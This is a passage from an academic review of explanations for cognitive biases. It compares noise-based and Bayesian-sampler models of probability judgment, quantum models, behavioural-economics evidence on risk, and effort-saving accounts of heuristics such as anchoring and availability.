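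The errors should therefore be most common when one event is unlikely, the other is likely, and nearly all cases of the first are also cases of the second. Studies of the conjunction fallacy have found this pattern. Costello and Watts also cite a 1991 study by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen whose results are hard to explain with the representativeness heuristic. Some of its questions were about the hair colour and number of eyes of imaginary aliens, for which nobody has a stereotype. Others joined statements about two different people, such as that Linda is a feminist activist and that Bill plays jazz. People committed the fallacy about as often on these questions as on the standard ones. This is evidence that resemblance isn't necessary for the fallacy, but it doesn't show that noise is the cause.

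### Combinations in which the noise cancels

Costello and Watts put more weight on a test that doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. Probability theory requires that, for any two events,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The last two terms count the same cases as the first two, so the expression equals zero. Replacing each probability p with its average noisy estimate, (1 − 2d)p + d, adds two d's and subtracts two, so they cancel. This leaves (1 − 2d) times the original expression, so the average should be zero for any amount of noise, even if all four estimates are biased. In other combinations, the numbers of plus and minus signs differ, so one or two d's should be left over.

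In the first experiment, 83 people estimated how often different kinds of weather occur in Ireland, alone and in 12 pairs, such as "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". About half of them gave probabilities, and the rest estimated how many of 100 random days would have that weather. Participants committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases. In 51%, they made the corresponding error with "or", judging "A or B" less likely than one of its parts. Yet the combination above averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, and it was no further from zero for people who committed more fallacies.

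The second experiment added questions such as "cold and not windy". Costello and Watts analysed 66 students' answers about nine pairs, and obtained these averages in percentage points:

| Combination of estimates | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | −3.90 |
| A + (B, not A) − B − (A, not B) | 0 | 3.82 |
| A + (B, not A) − (A or B) | d | 25.37 |
| B + (A, not B) − (A or B) | d | 22.51 |
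| (A, not B) + (A and B) − A | d | 26.50 |
| (B, not A) + (A and B) − B | d | 26.23 |
| (A, not B) + (B, not A) + (A and B) − (A or B) | 2d | 48.74 |
| (A, not B) + (B, not A) + 2(A and B) − A − B | 2d | 52.72 |

The lower six rows fit the model well. The model doesn't fix the value of d, but the four combinations that should equal d are within four points of each other, and the two that should equal 2d are close to twice as large. The top two rows fit less well. Costello and Watts pool them and get an average of −0.01, but pooling hides that the two rows differ from zero in opposite directions. Each would be over three standard errors from zero if the answers were independent.

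These results also imply that d is about 0.25, which is a lot of noise. Someone who misreads a quarter of their memories would, on average, give an impossible event a 25% chance. Costello and Watts expect deliberate reasoning to check the estimates occasionally, but that would be a second process, which the model doesn't describe.

They then calculated d for each student. Students with higher values committed more conjunction fallacies (r = 0.57) and more of the errors with "or" (r = 0.43). This fits the model, but part of the correlation comes from how they calculated d. A high estimate for "A and B" raises four of the six combinations that go into d, and it also makes a conjunction fallacy more likely.

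A heuristic can produce the cancellation without containing the rules of probability, although Costello and Watts argue that it would need them for the right errors to balance. Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues propose that people take a weighted average of the two events' probabilities, with more weight on the lower one for "and" and on the higher one for "or". Suppose the weights are 60% and 40%, and a person thinks ice is 20% likely and rain 80% likely. They would put "ice and rain" at 44% and "ice or rain" at 56%. These add up to 100%, the same as 20% plus 80%, so the errors cancel exactly even though the person isn't following probability theory. Costello and Watts acknowledge in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2016) that averaging also predicts the cancellation. But averaging puts the conjunction above its less likely part, so it predicts the conjunction fallacy at least half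 the time for every pair of events that aren't equally likely. In 1996, Fisk and Pidgeon found rates as low as 10% when both events were unlikely. Those low rates and the consistent leftovers are better evidence for the noise model than the cancellation is.

### Hedging instead of misreading

A person could give the same average estimates without misreading anything. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that people remember or imagine a few cases and read them correctly. They then make their estimate less extreme, because a few cases can be misleading. For example, someone who has thrown one ball at a coconut and knocked it down has a success rate of 100%, but one throw isn't enough evidence to conclude that they can't miss.

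The Bayesian way to hedge is to start with a prior belief about how large probabilities tend to be. In this model, the prior has the same effect as adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the sample. With β = 1, the single successful throw becomes two successes out of three, so the estimate is 67%. For N real cases and a true probability p, the average is

average estimate = (Np + β) / (N + 2β)

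With N = 8 and β = 1, the sampler's average estimate is (8p + 1)/10, or 0.8p + 0.1. The noise model gives the same formula with d = 0.1. The two models agree whenever d = β/(N + 2β), so the sampler makes the same average predictions for all the combinations in the table. In Marr's terms, the models describe different algorithms, and average estimates of simple events can't distinguish them.

More thought would affect them differently, though. In the sampler, the bias shrinks as people think of more cases. With N = 98 and β = 1, the formula becomes 0.98p + 0.01, so a 5% event gets an average estimate of 5.9%. If Aoife keeps misreading 10% of her memories, recalling more days makes her estimates less scattered, but their average stays at 14%.

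Zhu and colleagues tested a different prediction, about conditional probabilities. Suppose 10% of days are frosty, 10% are icy and 8% are both. If a day is frosty, the true chance that it is also icy is 80%. The sampler estimates this in the same way as any other probability and gives an average of 74%. In Costello and Watts's model, a person first picks out the frosty days and then counts the icy ones among them, with noise at both steps. If d = 0.1, they recognize 9 of the 10 frosty days in every 100, but mistake 9 of the other 90 for frosty. Half of the days they pick out are therefore not frosty, and few of those are icy, so the average estimate is only about 43%.

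In the first experiment, 59 students answered 20 questions about each of two pairs of closely related descriptions: "icy" and "frosty", which are rare in England, and "normal" and "typical", which are common. The test used four combinations of estimates for each pair. Costello and Watts's noise model predicts that all of these average zero, while the sampler predicts positive averages for the rare pair and negative averages for the common one. Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler also best fit the average answers of 40 students, while the noise model best fit those of 18 and unadjusted proportions best fit those of one.

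The second experiment, which asked 84 students about less strongly related pairs such as "cold" and "rainy", had a closer result. The same combinations of answers were too near zero to separate the models. The sampler best fitted the average answers of 52 students, and the noise model best fitted those of the other 32. When Zhu and colleagues tried to predict the whole spread of each student's answers instead of the averages, the sampler did better if they assumed small samples, but the noise model did better in this experiment once they allowed samples of 24 or more cases.

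Even the clearer result is mainly about how people handle conditional questions. Zhu and colleagues point out that one could change the noise model so that people recall only frosty days and then misread some of them. This version would predict the same averages as the sampler for every question in the experiments.

The hedging is also not fully rational. Before bringing any cases to mind, a person in this model gives 50% to "rain and wind", 50% to "rain without wind" and 50% to "rain", although the first two should add up to the third. Someone who set the priors consistently would get zero on average for all the combinations in the table, and people clearly don't. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people apply one rough prior to everything because it is simpler and because it is often unclear whether a question is about one event or two.

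### Noise at different points in memory

Neither of these models was designed to cover every known bias. Costello and Watts (2014) explain four and state that they don't address base-rate neglect or confirmation bias. Hilbert's *Toward a Synthesis of Cognitive Biases* (2012) covers eight, using the mathematics that engineers developed for noisy communication lines. In his model, evidence passes through memory and comes out as an estimate, and some items get mixed up with others along the way.

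In a 1970 experiment, DuCharme told people someone's height and asked how likely that person was to be a man. In DuCharme's data, men made up 92% of people taller than 167.1 cm. If someone remembers whether a tall person was a man or a woman correctly 90% of the time and confuses the two otherwise, this noise lowers their average estimate to about 84%. People's estimates were in fact too low. For middling heights, where 51% of people were men, DuCharme found no bias, as the noise model predicts.

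A similar thing happens when people estimate numbers. Hilbert analyses 47,120 judgments from an experiment by Hockley, in which people saw words up to three times and said how often each had appeared. When a word appeared for the third time, 74.2% of answers were right, 23.4% were "second" and 2.4% were "first". The average answer was 2.72 rather than 3, because "third" was the highest possible answer and so every mistake lowered the average.

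Hilbert's most surprising case is a kind of stereotyping. In a 1976 experiment by Hamilton and Gifford, people read about 18 good and 8 bad acts by members of a larger group, and 9 good and 4 bad acts by members of a smaller one. Bad acts made up 31% of the total for each group, but people formed a worse impression of the smaller group. If a fifth of the acts are randomly reassigned among the four categories in memory, the larger group's 18 good acts shrink to about 16, while the smaller group's 4 bad acts grow to about 5. The remembered proportion of bad acts is then 34% for the larger group and 36% for the smaller one. This difference is small, but it arises without any dislike of the smaller group or any belief about it. Noise could therefore supply the prior belief that Oeberst and Imhoff's account requires.

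Noise also gives a different explanation of the better-than-average effect, which Oeberst and Imhoff trace to the belief "I am good". People know more about themselves than about others, so their estimates for others should contain more noise and be pulled further towards the middle. If everyone does well on an easy quiz, people will underestimate others' scores more than their own and conclude that they are above average. On a hard quiz, they should conclude that they are below average, which the belief "I am good" doesn't predict.

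Hilbert claims only that noise is sufficient to produce these biases, and uses Occam's razor to argue that it is the most likely explanation. But the eight biases require four kinds of noise, which differ in where the noise enters and in whether one compares estimates with evidence or evidence with estimates. If a person can have a lot of noise in storing information but little in retrieving it, or the reverse, then Hilbert's account is pluralist, with several mechanisms that are all called noise.

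There are also many biases that this sort of noise can't produce. Hilbert notes that computer simulations of noisy memory have reproduced several more, including hindsight bias and base-rate neglect, but thinks that framing and anchoring may need a substantially different model. The simpler models also can't explain the common answer of 80% in the cab problem, because the correct answer is 41% and their noise or hedging only pulls estimates towards 50%. Costello and Watts's more complicated rule for conditional probabilities gives about 37% when d = 0.1. If the theory doesn't cover the cab problem because people read the numbers rather than recalling them, then it leaves out one of the best-known demonstrations of bias.

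### Prices, savings and lotteries

Economists have found similar patterns in what people do with money. On average, people overvalue a small chance of winning a prize and undervalue a large chance. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, describes this as probability weighting, in which people choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Economists have often treated these weights as part of people's attitude to risk, but noise could produce much the same pattern. If someone treats a 10% chance of $25 as an 18% chance, they will pay up to $4.50 for it, although it is worth only $2.50 on average.

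In a 2023 article, Enke and Graeber tested this by asking people how much they trusted their own answers. Participants put a price on a lottery and then said how certain they were that the price matched what the lottery was worth to them. In another task, they saw coloured balls drawn from one of two bags, estimated how likely it was that the balls came from each bag, and said how sure they were that their estimate was close to the correct one. Enke and Graeber call people's doubt about their own answers cognitive uncertainty. People with more of it changed their prices less as the chance of winning rose, and their estimates about the bags stayed closer to 50%. When Enke and Graeber made the problems harder, for instance by giving probabilities that people had to work out, uncertainty increased and both patterns became stronger. The correlation is therefore less likely to reflect only stable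 differences between cautious and confident people.

Enke, Graeber, Oprea and Yang later looked for the same weak response in more than 30 experiments, 20 of which other experts had proposed. In each, they varied a number that ought to matter, such as the interest rate in a decision about saving, and measured how much people's decisions changed. In 93% of the experiments, people who were less certain changed their decisions less. When a problem had a correct solution, people always responded too weakly on average. This is an unusually broad result for research on biases. However, a weak response could have several causes. People could misperceive the number, deliberately stay near a safe middle value, or not bother to work out how much it matters. *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics* (Enke, 2024) lists noisy approximation as only one of five kinds of simplifying strategy.

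Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared lotteries with riskless versions of them. In an ordinary lottery, participants might see 100 boxes, of which 10 contain $25 and the rest nothing, and receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they receive one hundredth of the contents of every box. This is $2.50 for certain, so attitudes to risk shouldn't affect how people value it. Yet across five similar experiments, people valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. They overvalued mirrors of lotteries with a small chance of winning and undervalued mirrors of those with a large chance. They also seemed to show loss aversion, or giving losses more weight than equal gains, in tasks where they couldn't lose anything. People who showed these patterns most strongly with mirrors tended to show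 them most strongly with lotteries.

A less interesting explanation is that many participants didn't understand the mirrors. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, responds to four critics who re-analysed the data and found that 75% of participants had made at least one error in the training questions. Participants also gave a lower value to a plainly better option 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. When the critics excluded everyone who had made an error and looked at the median of the rest, the pattern in the mirrors seemed to disappear.

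Oprea replies that this depends on using the median. Among the same 25% of participants, the pattern still appears in the mean, and statistical tests still detect it. The mean can show a bias that only some people have, so both sides may be right about the numbers. Dropping people who made mistakes is also debatable in a study of whether mistakes explain behaviour, since it removes the people who should show the effect most if the theory is right. But if some of them thought a mirror was a lottery, their answers aren't evidence about riskless choices. The experiments therefore make it plausible that some apparent attitudes to risk are errors, but it is unclear how much of the behaviour errors explain.

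Oprea adds in a *Reply to Data Colada* that the article doesn't reject prospect theory, which was always meant to describe choices. The disagreement is about what causes those choices. A complicated problem could also make people use a shortcut, so complexity is not the same as noise. *Noise and Bias*, a talk from March 2026, presents a model in which people sometimes calculate values imprecisely and sometimes follow a simple rule. The talk describes two experiments that supported the model's predictions.

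### Errors that are too frequent for simple noise

In the Linda problem, 85% of students ranked "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". Simple noise can't produce a rate that high. Even if every bank teller who resembled Linda were a feminist, the two probability estimates would have the same average, so the estimate for "bank teller and feminist" would be higher at most half the time.

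Costello and Watts first replied that features of Tversky and Kahneman's task inflated the figure. When people bet on the statements or think about how many women out of 100 fit each one, the fallacy rate usually falls to between 10% and 50%. This answer is only partial, because most of Tversky and Kahneman's subjects still favoured the conjunction when they bet on the statements or rated them on a scale. Fisk and Pidgeon also found rates of up to 85% for some pairs of events.

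The 2016 article therefore added more noise for conjunctions, because someone judging "A and B" can get either part wrong. Suppose the probability of misreading is 10% for "bank teller" but 15% for "feminist bank teller". The average estimate for the first is still 14%. For the second, it is 0.7 × 4% + 15%, or 17.8%. The conjunction now has the higher average, and with 100 memories its estimate is higher about three times in four. In the Bayesian sampler, if checking two things takes longer, people may consider five cases instead of eight, which leads to more hedging and has almost the same effect as the added noise.

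*First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) objects that there is no prior reason to assume different amounts of noise for single events and conjunctions. However, people's repeated estimates vary more for conjunctions than for single events, which is some evidence for the assumption. The paper also argues that noise matters only for very likely or very unlikely events, whereas the conjunction fallacy occurs more widely. Simple noise can reverse the order of two estimates anywhere on the scale if the true probabilities are close. But extra noise raises the average estimate of a conjunction only if its true probability is below 50%. If A has a probability of 80% and "A and B" has 70%, the average estimates in the example would be 74% and 64%, and the fallacy would be rare. High fallacy rates for likely conjunctions would therefore count against the model.

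The original addition test was attractive because its errors should have cancelled for every pair of events. With the extra noise, they no longer cancel exactly. If the additional misreading probability is 5%, the expected result is 10 percentage points × (P(A) + P(B) − 1). For two events that each have a 20% probability, that is −6 points. The average can still be near zero across a mixture of likely and unlikely events, but Zhu and colleagues report that individual pairs depart from zero in a predictable way.

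The fallacy is more common when people choose between the two statements than when they estimate the probability of each. This is also strange, because someone comparing the statements could use the same remembered women for both, and would then never count more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people keep only a summary of each sample, so they draw a new one for the second statement. They also suggest that people draw fewer cases when they don't have to give a number. Both are possible, but they are extra assumptions made to fit the result.

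Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, argue that the conjunction fallacy depends on how strongly a description supports the added detail, not on noise. In a 2013 experiment, Tentori, Crupi and Russo described someone with a degree in violin performance. People were more likely to commit the fallacy with "is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons" than with "is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella". Simple noise predicts the opposite, because almost every mountaineer owns an umbrella. The umbrella version is therefore closer in probability to "is an expert mountaineer", and noise should reverse the order of the two more often. The result fits Crupi and Tentori's explanation because the degree is evidence that the person gives music lessons but not that they own an umbrella.

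Zhu and colleagues accept that their basic sampler can't produce this kind of reversal, while Costello and Watts's model can do so only with suitable settings. But they also cite other data in which stronger support for the added detail went with fewer fallacies, so support doesn't explain everything either. Crupi and Tentori add that even if noise were the whole cause, a person who reasons correctly from misread memories would still end up with systematically wrong probabilities, so "rational" would describe the method and not the judgments.

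Quantum-probability models instead replace ordinary probability theory with mathematics from quantum physics, but they don't require quantum processes in the brain. They represent a person's state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the square of the cosine of the angle between the two. After the person considers an answer, the arrow turns to that answer's direction, so thinking about one question can change the probabilities of the answers to the next.

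Suppose that the description of Linda puts the arrow 20° from "feminist" and 80° from "bank teller", with 60° between those two. If people directly judge whether she is a bank teller, the probability is cos² 80°, or 3%. If they think about feminism first, the probability that she is both is cos² 20° × cos² 60°, or 22%. The conjunction is then far more probable than one of its parts, even without noise. Similarly, two polarizing filters at right angles block light, but a third placed diagonally between them lets some through.

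The quantum model explains high fallacy rates more directly than extra noise does. However, it also predicts the values of combinations of estimates like those in the table, and Zhu and colleagues report that when Costello, Watts and others compared the two models, the noise model matched people's answers better. Unlike simple noise or the basic sampler, the quantum model predicts order effects, in which people's answers to two questions depend on which comes first. A sampler could also predict them if the cases that came to mind for one question influenced which cases came to mind next. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) develops a version in which each case depends on the one before.

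## The view that biases come from saving mental effort

In the Bayesian sampler model, people would give less biased answers if they brought more cases to mind, but that would take longer. Many psychologists think that people save effort in this and similar ways in most of their judgments, and that this causes a large share of the named biases. They disagree about what people skip and whether skipping it is a mistake.

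### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed in *Representativeness Revisited* that heuristics share a common process, attribute substitution. A person trying to judge one thing (the target attribute) unknowingly judges a related thing that comes to mind more easily (the heuristic attribute). For example, someone estimating what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year may go by how easily they can think of quick break-ups.

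This substitution happens only if the target attribute is hard to judge. A question like "What is your birthday?" doesn't require a substitute because people can answer it directly. A related attribute also has to come to mind easily. The mind registers some attributes automatically, such as similarity and pleasantness, and an earlier question can bring up others. Finally, the person has to fail to notice the substitution. Psychologists often call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2, and in this account System 2 does not correct the easy answer.

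Kahneman uses a puzzle of Frederick's to illustrate how little System 2 checks. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The answer is 5 cents. Half of 93 Princeton students and 56% of 293 students at Michigan got it wrong. They may have had some sense that they were wrong, though. In 2013 De Neys, Rossi and Houdé found that people who gave the wrong answer were less confident in it than in their answer to a similar puzzle without a tempting wrong answer.

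In 1973, Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people's answers to the easier question predict their answers to the harder one. They wrote a sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., who is orderly, writes dully and has little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another estimated how many students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Kahneman and Tversky had designed the sketch to fit the smaller fields, so resemblance and size had a correlation of −0.65. They also told the third group that the sketch was based on dubious personality tests from Tom's school days. Given such poor evidence, this group should have relied mainly on the size of the fields and ranked the larger ones higher, even though Tom generally resembled their students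 less. Instead, their ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with resemblance.

That figure compares group averages, which hide differences between people. It shows that resemblance determined the typical ranking, but not that each student ignored everything else.

A 1988 study by Strack, Martin and Schwarz changed which attribute came to mind. Students rated how happy they were with their lives overall and then reported how often they had gone on dates in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated in this order, but when the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. According to Kahneman, the dating question brought up a feeling about one's love life, which then replaced a judgment of life as a whole. Perhaps the students took the happiness question to be about dating too. Kahneman accepts that people sometimes reinterpret questions in this way, but doubts that it explains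 substitution in general, since educated people know that probability and similarity are different.

Attribute substitution could explain many different judgments. In a study by Kahneman and Ritov, people ranked 37 public causes in nearly the same order whether the question was about importance, donations, political support or moral satisfaction. They could have based all four answers on a single feeling about each cause. But the account excludes anchoring, one of the three original heuristics. The wheel of fortune brings to mind a value for the same quantity that people are estimating, so they haven't switched to another question. Kahneman also concedes that psychologists have no general theory of why some thoughts come to mind more easily than others, so it is often hard to predict which easier question people will answer. Researchers can at least check whether a question is easier, because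 hard judgments should take longer and get worse by more when people make them while remembering a string of digits.

### Five ways to do less work

Shah and Oppenheimer (2008), in *Heuristics Made Easy*, treat substitution as only part of how people save effort. They start from a thorough method called the weighted additive rule. To choose a flat this way, a person scores each flat on every relevant feature, multiplies each score by how much the feature matters, adds up the results and picks the highest total. For ten flats and six features, that means finding 60 scores and doing 60 multiplications. The method involves five tasks, and people can cut back on any of them:

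| Task | How to save effort | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify all the relevant cues (pieces of information) | Examine fewer cues | Look only at rent and location |
| Find and remember their values | Use values that are easier to retrieve or store | Remember "cheaper than the last one" rather than the rent |
| Decide how much each cue matters | Simplify the weights | Count every feature equally |
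| Combine the cues into a total | Combine less information | Check that each feature is good enough, without working out a total |
| Compare all the alternatives | Examine fewer alternatives | Consider only the first three flats that come up |

Availability saves effort in three of these five ways. It uses a single cue, how easily examples come to mind, which is easy to retrieve and doesn't have to be combined with other cues. Anchoring also starts with something easy to retrieve, the number a person has just seen. The person then stops adjusting at the first value that seems plausible, without considering the others. The two heuristics therefore share only one of the five ways.

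Shah and Oppenheimer stress that the five ways of saving effort can operate separately. Their framework gives heuristics a shared purpose at Marr's computational level but allows for several processes. The framework also helps shorten the list of heuristics. Marketing researchers have named separate heuristics for judging a product by its brand, its country of origin and its price, but all three rely on a cue that is easy to retrieve.

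Shah and Oppenheimer also think researchers have applied attribute substitution too loosely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for instance, suggested that people follow a moral heuristic of punishing betrayals of trust, and noted that about two thirds of participants did so. But a preference for punishing betrayals could simply be a moral opinion. To show substitution, he would need evidence that people answered "Is this a betrayal?" in place of "Is this wrong?", that the first question was easier, and that they used no other information.

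Shah and Oppenheimer define heuristics as methods that save effort, and suggest that a supposed heuristic that saves none may not be a heuristic. This is a weakness in their framework, because it means no experiment could show that heuristics don't save effort. Experiments can still show whether a particular habit depends on saving effort. In a 2000 study by Roch and colleagues, people whose minds were busy with another task tended to split goods equally with others, while people with more attention to spare adjusted the split in their own favour.

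### Cognitive misers and missing knowledge

The psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor introduced the term "cognitive miser" in 1984 for the idea that people take mental shortcuts whenever they can. Keith Stanovich, another psychologist, developed this into a more detailed account of how reasoning fails. In his account, people sometimes never begin to think deliberately, or they begin but can't hold on to the correct reasoning long enough to override their first answer. They can also think hard but start from the simplest picture of the problem, as when someone tests only the hypothesis they already have in mind. Stanovich calls this failure focal bias.

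Stanovich adds that deliberate thinking needs what he calls mindware, meaning the rules and strategies a person has learned. Someone who has never learned to combine a base rate with a witness's accuracy may get the cab problem wrong even after an hour of hard thought. Mindware can also be false, such as the belief that one knows one's own mind well. These errors don't come from saving effort, so his account gives biases more than one cause, though people often cite it for the idea of the cognitive miser.

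People may also know a rule and be willing to think, but not realize that the rule applies. In a 1984 experiment by Zukier and Pepitone, people relied more on base rates when told to think like statisticians than when told to think like psychologists. Nisbett and colleagues found that problems about games of chance prompted statistical reasoning more often than problems of the same form about people's characters. Laziness alone does not easily explain these differences, because the statistics were equally difficult in both versions.

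### When it makes sense to stop early

In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2019) explain behaviour as the best use of limited time and computation, whereas a cognitive miser saves more effort than is sensible. Wesslen, Markant and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations*. Researchers define a problem and its ideal solution, and specify which operations the mind can carry out and how much time and computation each takes. They then work out the best method available within those limits, compare its predictions with what people do, and revise their assumptions if the two don't match.

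On this view, people adjusting away from an anchor should stop once another step would take more effort than the added accuracy is worth. Suppose a first guess is 100 units from the truth, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, and a step is worth the effort only if it removes at least 4 units. People should then stop adjusting once the error falls below 40 units, because the next step would remove less than 4.

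| Steps | Error left | Cost of steps | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 20 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 43.0 | 32 | 75.0 |
| 9 | 38.7 | 36 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 40 | 74.9 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 80 | 92.2 |

The best choice is nine steps, which leaves an error of about 39 units in the direction of the first guess. Someone who took 20 steps would be more accurate but worse off overall.

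People don't know how far their guess is from the truth, or they could go straight there. In the full model, they therefore choose a number of steps that suits the problem on average. After nine steps, 39% of the original distance remains, whatever that distance was, so the bias grows in proportion to the distance. For example, a first guess that is 200 units off leaves an error of 77, and one that is 50 units off leaves an error of 19.

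In the full model, a person starts at the anchor, considers a random change to their current guess and compares how plausible the two values are. They usually move to the new value if it is more plausible, and occasionally even if it is less plausible. After many steps, the starting point no longer matters, but after only a few, the guess still tends to be near the anchor. *A Rational Perspective on Anchoring-and-Adjustment* uses this model to explain ten findings about anchoring, including why paying people for accuracy affects some anchors more than others.

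In *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes*, Fumarola, Kusmierz and Dekker (2024) object that comparing how plausible two values are requires a person to consult everything they know about the question at once, which saves little time. In their model, each step brings in only one more piece of information. Both models produce adjustment that stops too soon, so observing this wouldn't show which one is right.

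### Why it can help to imagine disasters

Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths explain availability by proposing that people save effort by imagining only a few outcomes, and that they do best if they favour extreme ones. Suppose Priya owns a £10,000 boat that has a 1% chance of sinking in a storm this year, so her average loss is £100. She can imagine only five possible years, and she draws them according to their true probability. About 95% of the time, the boat survives all five and she estimates her loss at zero. Otherwise it sinks at least once and she estimates £2,000 or more. Over many such draws her estimates would average £100, but each one would be far from that figure.

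She can estimate the average loss more accurately by imagining the boat sinking half the time. That is 50 times too often, so she counts each sinking as a fiftieth of its cost, or £200. If the boat sinks in two of the five imagined years, her estimate is £80, and if it sinks in three, £120. About 94% of the time, her estimate is between £40 and £160.

The bias appears when Priya judges how *common* sinkings are from the cases that came to mind. To get this right, she has to divide the number of imagined sinkings by 50. If she divides by only 10, she will put the risk at 5% rather than 1%. Extreme sampling therefore distorts her judgment of frequency only if she corrects for it too little.

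This is a plausible reason why people overestimate the risk of plane crashes and shark attacks. It fits some other availability effects less well, such as the effect found with lists of famous names, where nothing extreme was at stake.

Lieder (2020) argues that neither anchoring nor availability is good evidence that people are irrational, and adds that Tenenbaum and Griffiths gave a rational account of representativeness in 2001. The same general approach could then explain all three original heuristics. But in the anchoring model people stop a series of adjustments early, while in the availability model they choose which outcomes to imagine, and a person might do one of these well and the other badly.

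### Charging people for time and for mistakes

If people stop adjusting when further adjustment is no longer worthwhile, they should adjust less when taking time is penalized and more when errors are penalized. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with predictions about buses. Participants studied ten examples of when a bus had left. They then saw when a passenger had reached the stop and predicted when he would depart. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points. In some rounds participants lost 30 points for every second they took, in some they lost 10 points for each unit of error, and in others both penalties or neither applied.

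The first experiment's analysis included 24 people, who chose their own starting points. The second's included 43 people, who first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time (the anchor). The table shows how much of the distance from the starting point to the correct answer people covered on average.

| Time | Errors | Own starting point | Anchor supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
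| Free | Free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Free | Costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Costly | Free | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Costly | Costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |

When people used their own starting points, they covered an average of 50.7% of the distance if time was free and 31.0% if it was costly. Charging for errors raised the average from 31.6% to 50.1%. The averages changed in the same directions when the researchers supplied the anchor. Tversky and Kahneman, by contrast, had found that paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect of the wheel of fortune.

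The percentages are a poor measure of anchoring. The delays were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have predicted less extreme delays than the ones that occurred, and would have seemed to adjust too little. The differences between conditions are better evidence, and they show that people based their predictions more on the relevant information when accuracy was rewarded. However, people could have done this without adjusting from an anchor in steps. Lieder and colleagues recognized this problem in their first experiment, so they supplied anchors in the second. People predicted an average delay of 12.1 minutes when the anchor was late and 10.0 minutes when it was early. The anchors therefore had an effect, but people may also have taken them as hints. The researchers add that two levels of cost can't show whether effort changes gradually, as their model predicts, or whether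 people just switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking.

### Does anchoring involve adjustment at all?

Epley and Gilovich, in *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), argued that people adjust from only some anchors. Someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 100°C, which they know is wrong but fairly close. Epley and Gilovich found evidence that people adjust from self-generated anchors like this one, but not from uncertain numbers that somebody else supplied. If they are right, the wheel of fortune influences estimates through some other process, and anchoring alone involves two mechanisms.

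Later attempts to show that effort affects anchoring have had little success. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat a 2006 study by Epley and Gilovich. In 2021 Kroworsch and colleagues found evidence that warning people about anchoring doesn't change how far they adjust from their own starting points. In 2024 another team found that anchoring was robust but didn't depend on warnings, a demanding second task or how much people enjoy thinking.

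Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, then tested the central prediction that people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. They found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants. Two of the studies used a visual scale or a choice between two answers so that people could respond faster, but the anchors had no effect in either, so these studies provide little evidence about adjustment. The other two used more standard tasks, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They would discard the current model of insufficient adjustment, but they still think some other adjustment model is the most promising explanation of anchoring.

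A defender of the resource-rational model could reply that setting a deadline is different from putting a price on time. If people had already stopped adjusting before the deadline, a shorter one would make no difference unless it interrupted their adjustment. This reply is testable, because a short enough deadline should bring their answers closer to the anchor. For now, there is better evidence that people are more accurate when they are paid for accuracy than that anchoring results from stopping too soon.

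Time pressure does seem to affect some other biases. People usually prefer a sure gain to a gamble on a larger one, but would rather gamble than accept a sure loss. Kirchler and colleagues found that people under time pressure became more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble on losses. Fumarola and colleagues show that their anchoring model produces this result, although they built it to explain existing findings. They also note that earlier experiments with large rewards and plenty of time still found the usual pattern, so time pressure may strengthen these preferences but can't be the whole reason for them.

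### Explaining bias by limits that only the bias reveals

Korteling, Brouwer and Toet (2018) raise a more general objection in *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias*. They argue that explanations based on limited mental capacity are often circular. Psychologists explain a bias by saying that the task exceeded people's capacity, but their only evidence that it did is the bias. Limited capacity also doesn't explain why errors lean a particular way, since a tired person could just as easily be underconfident as overconfident.

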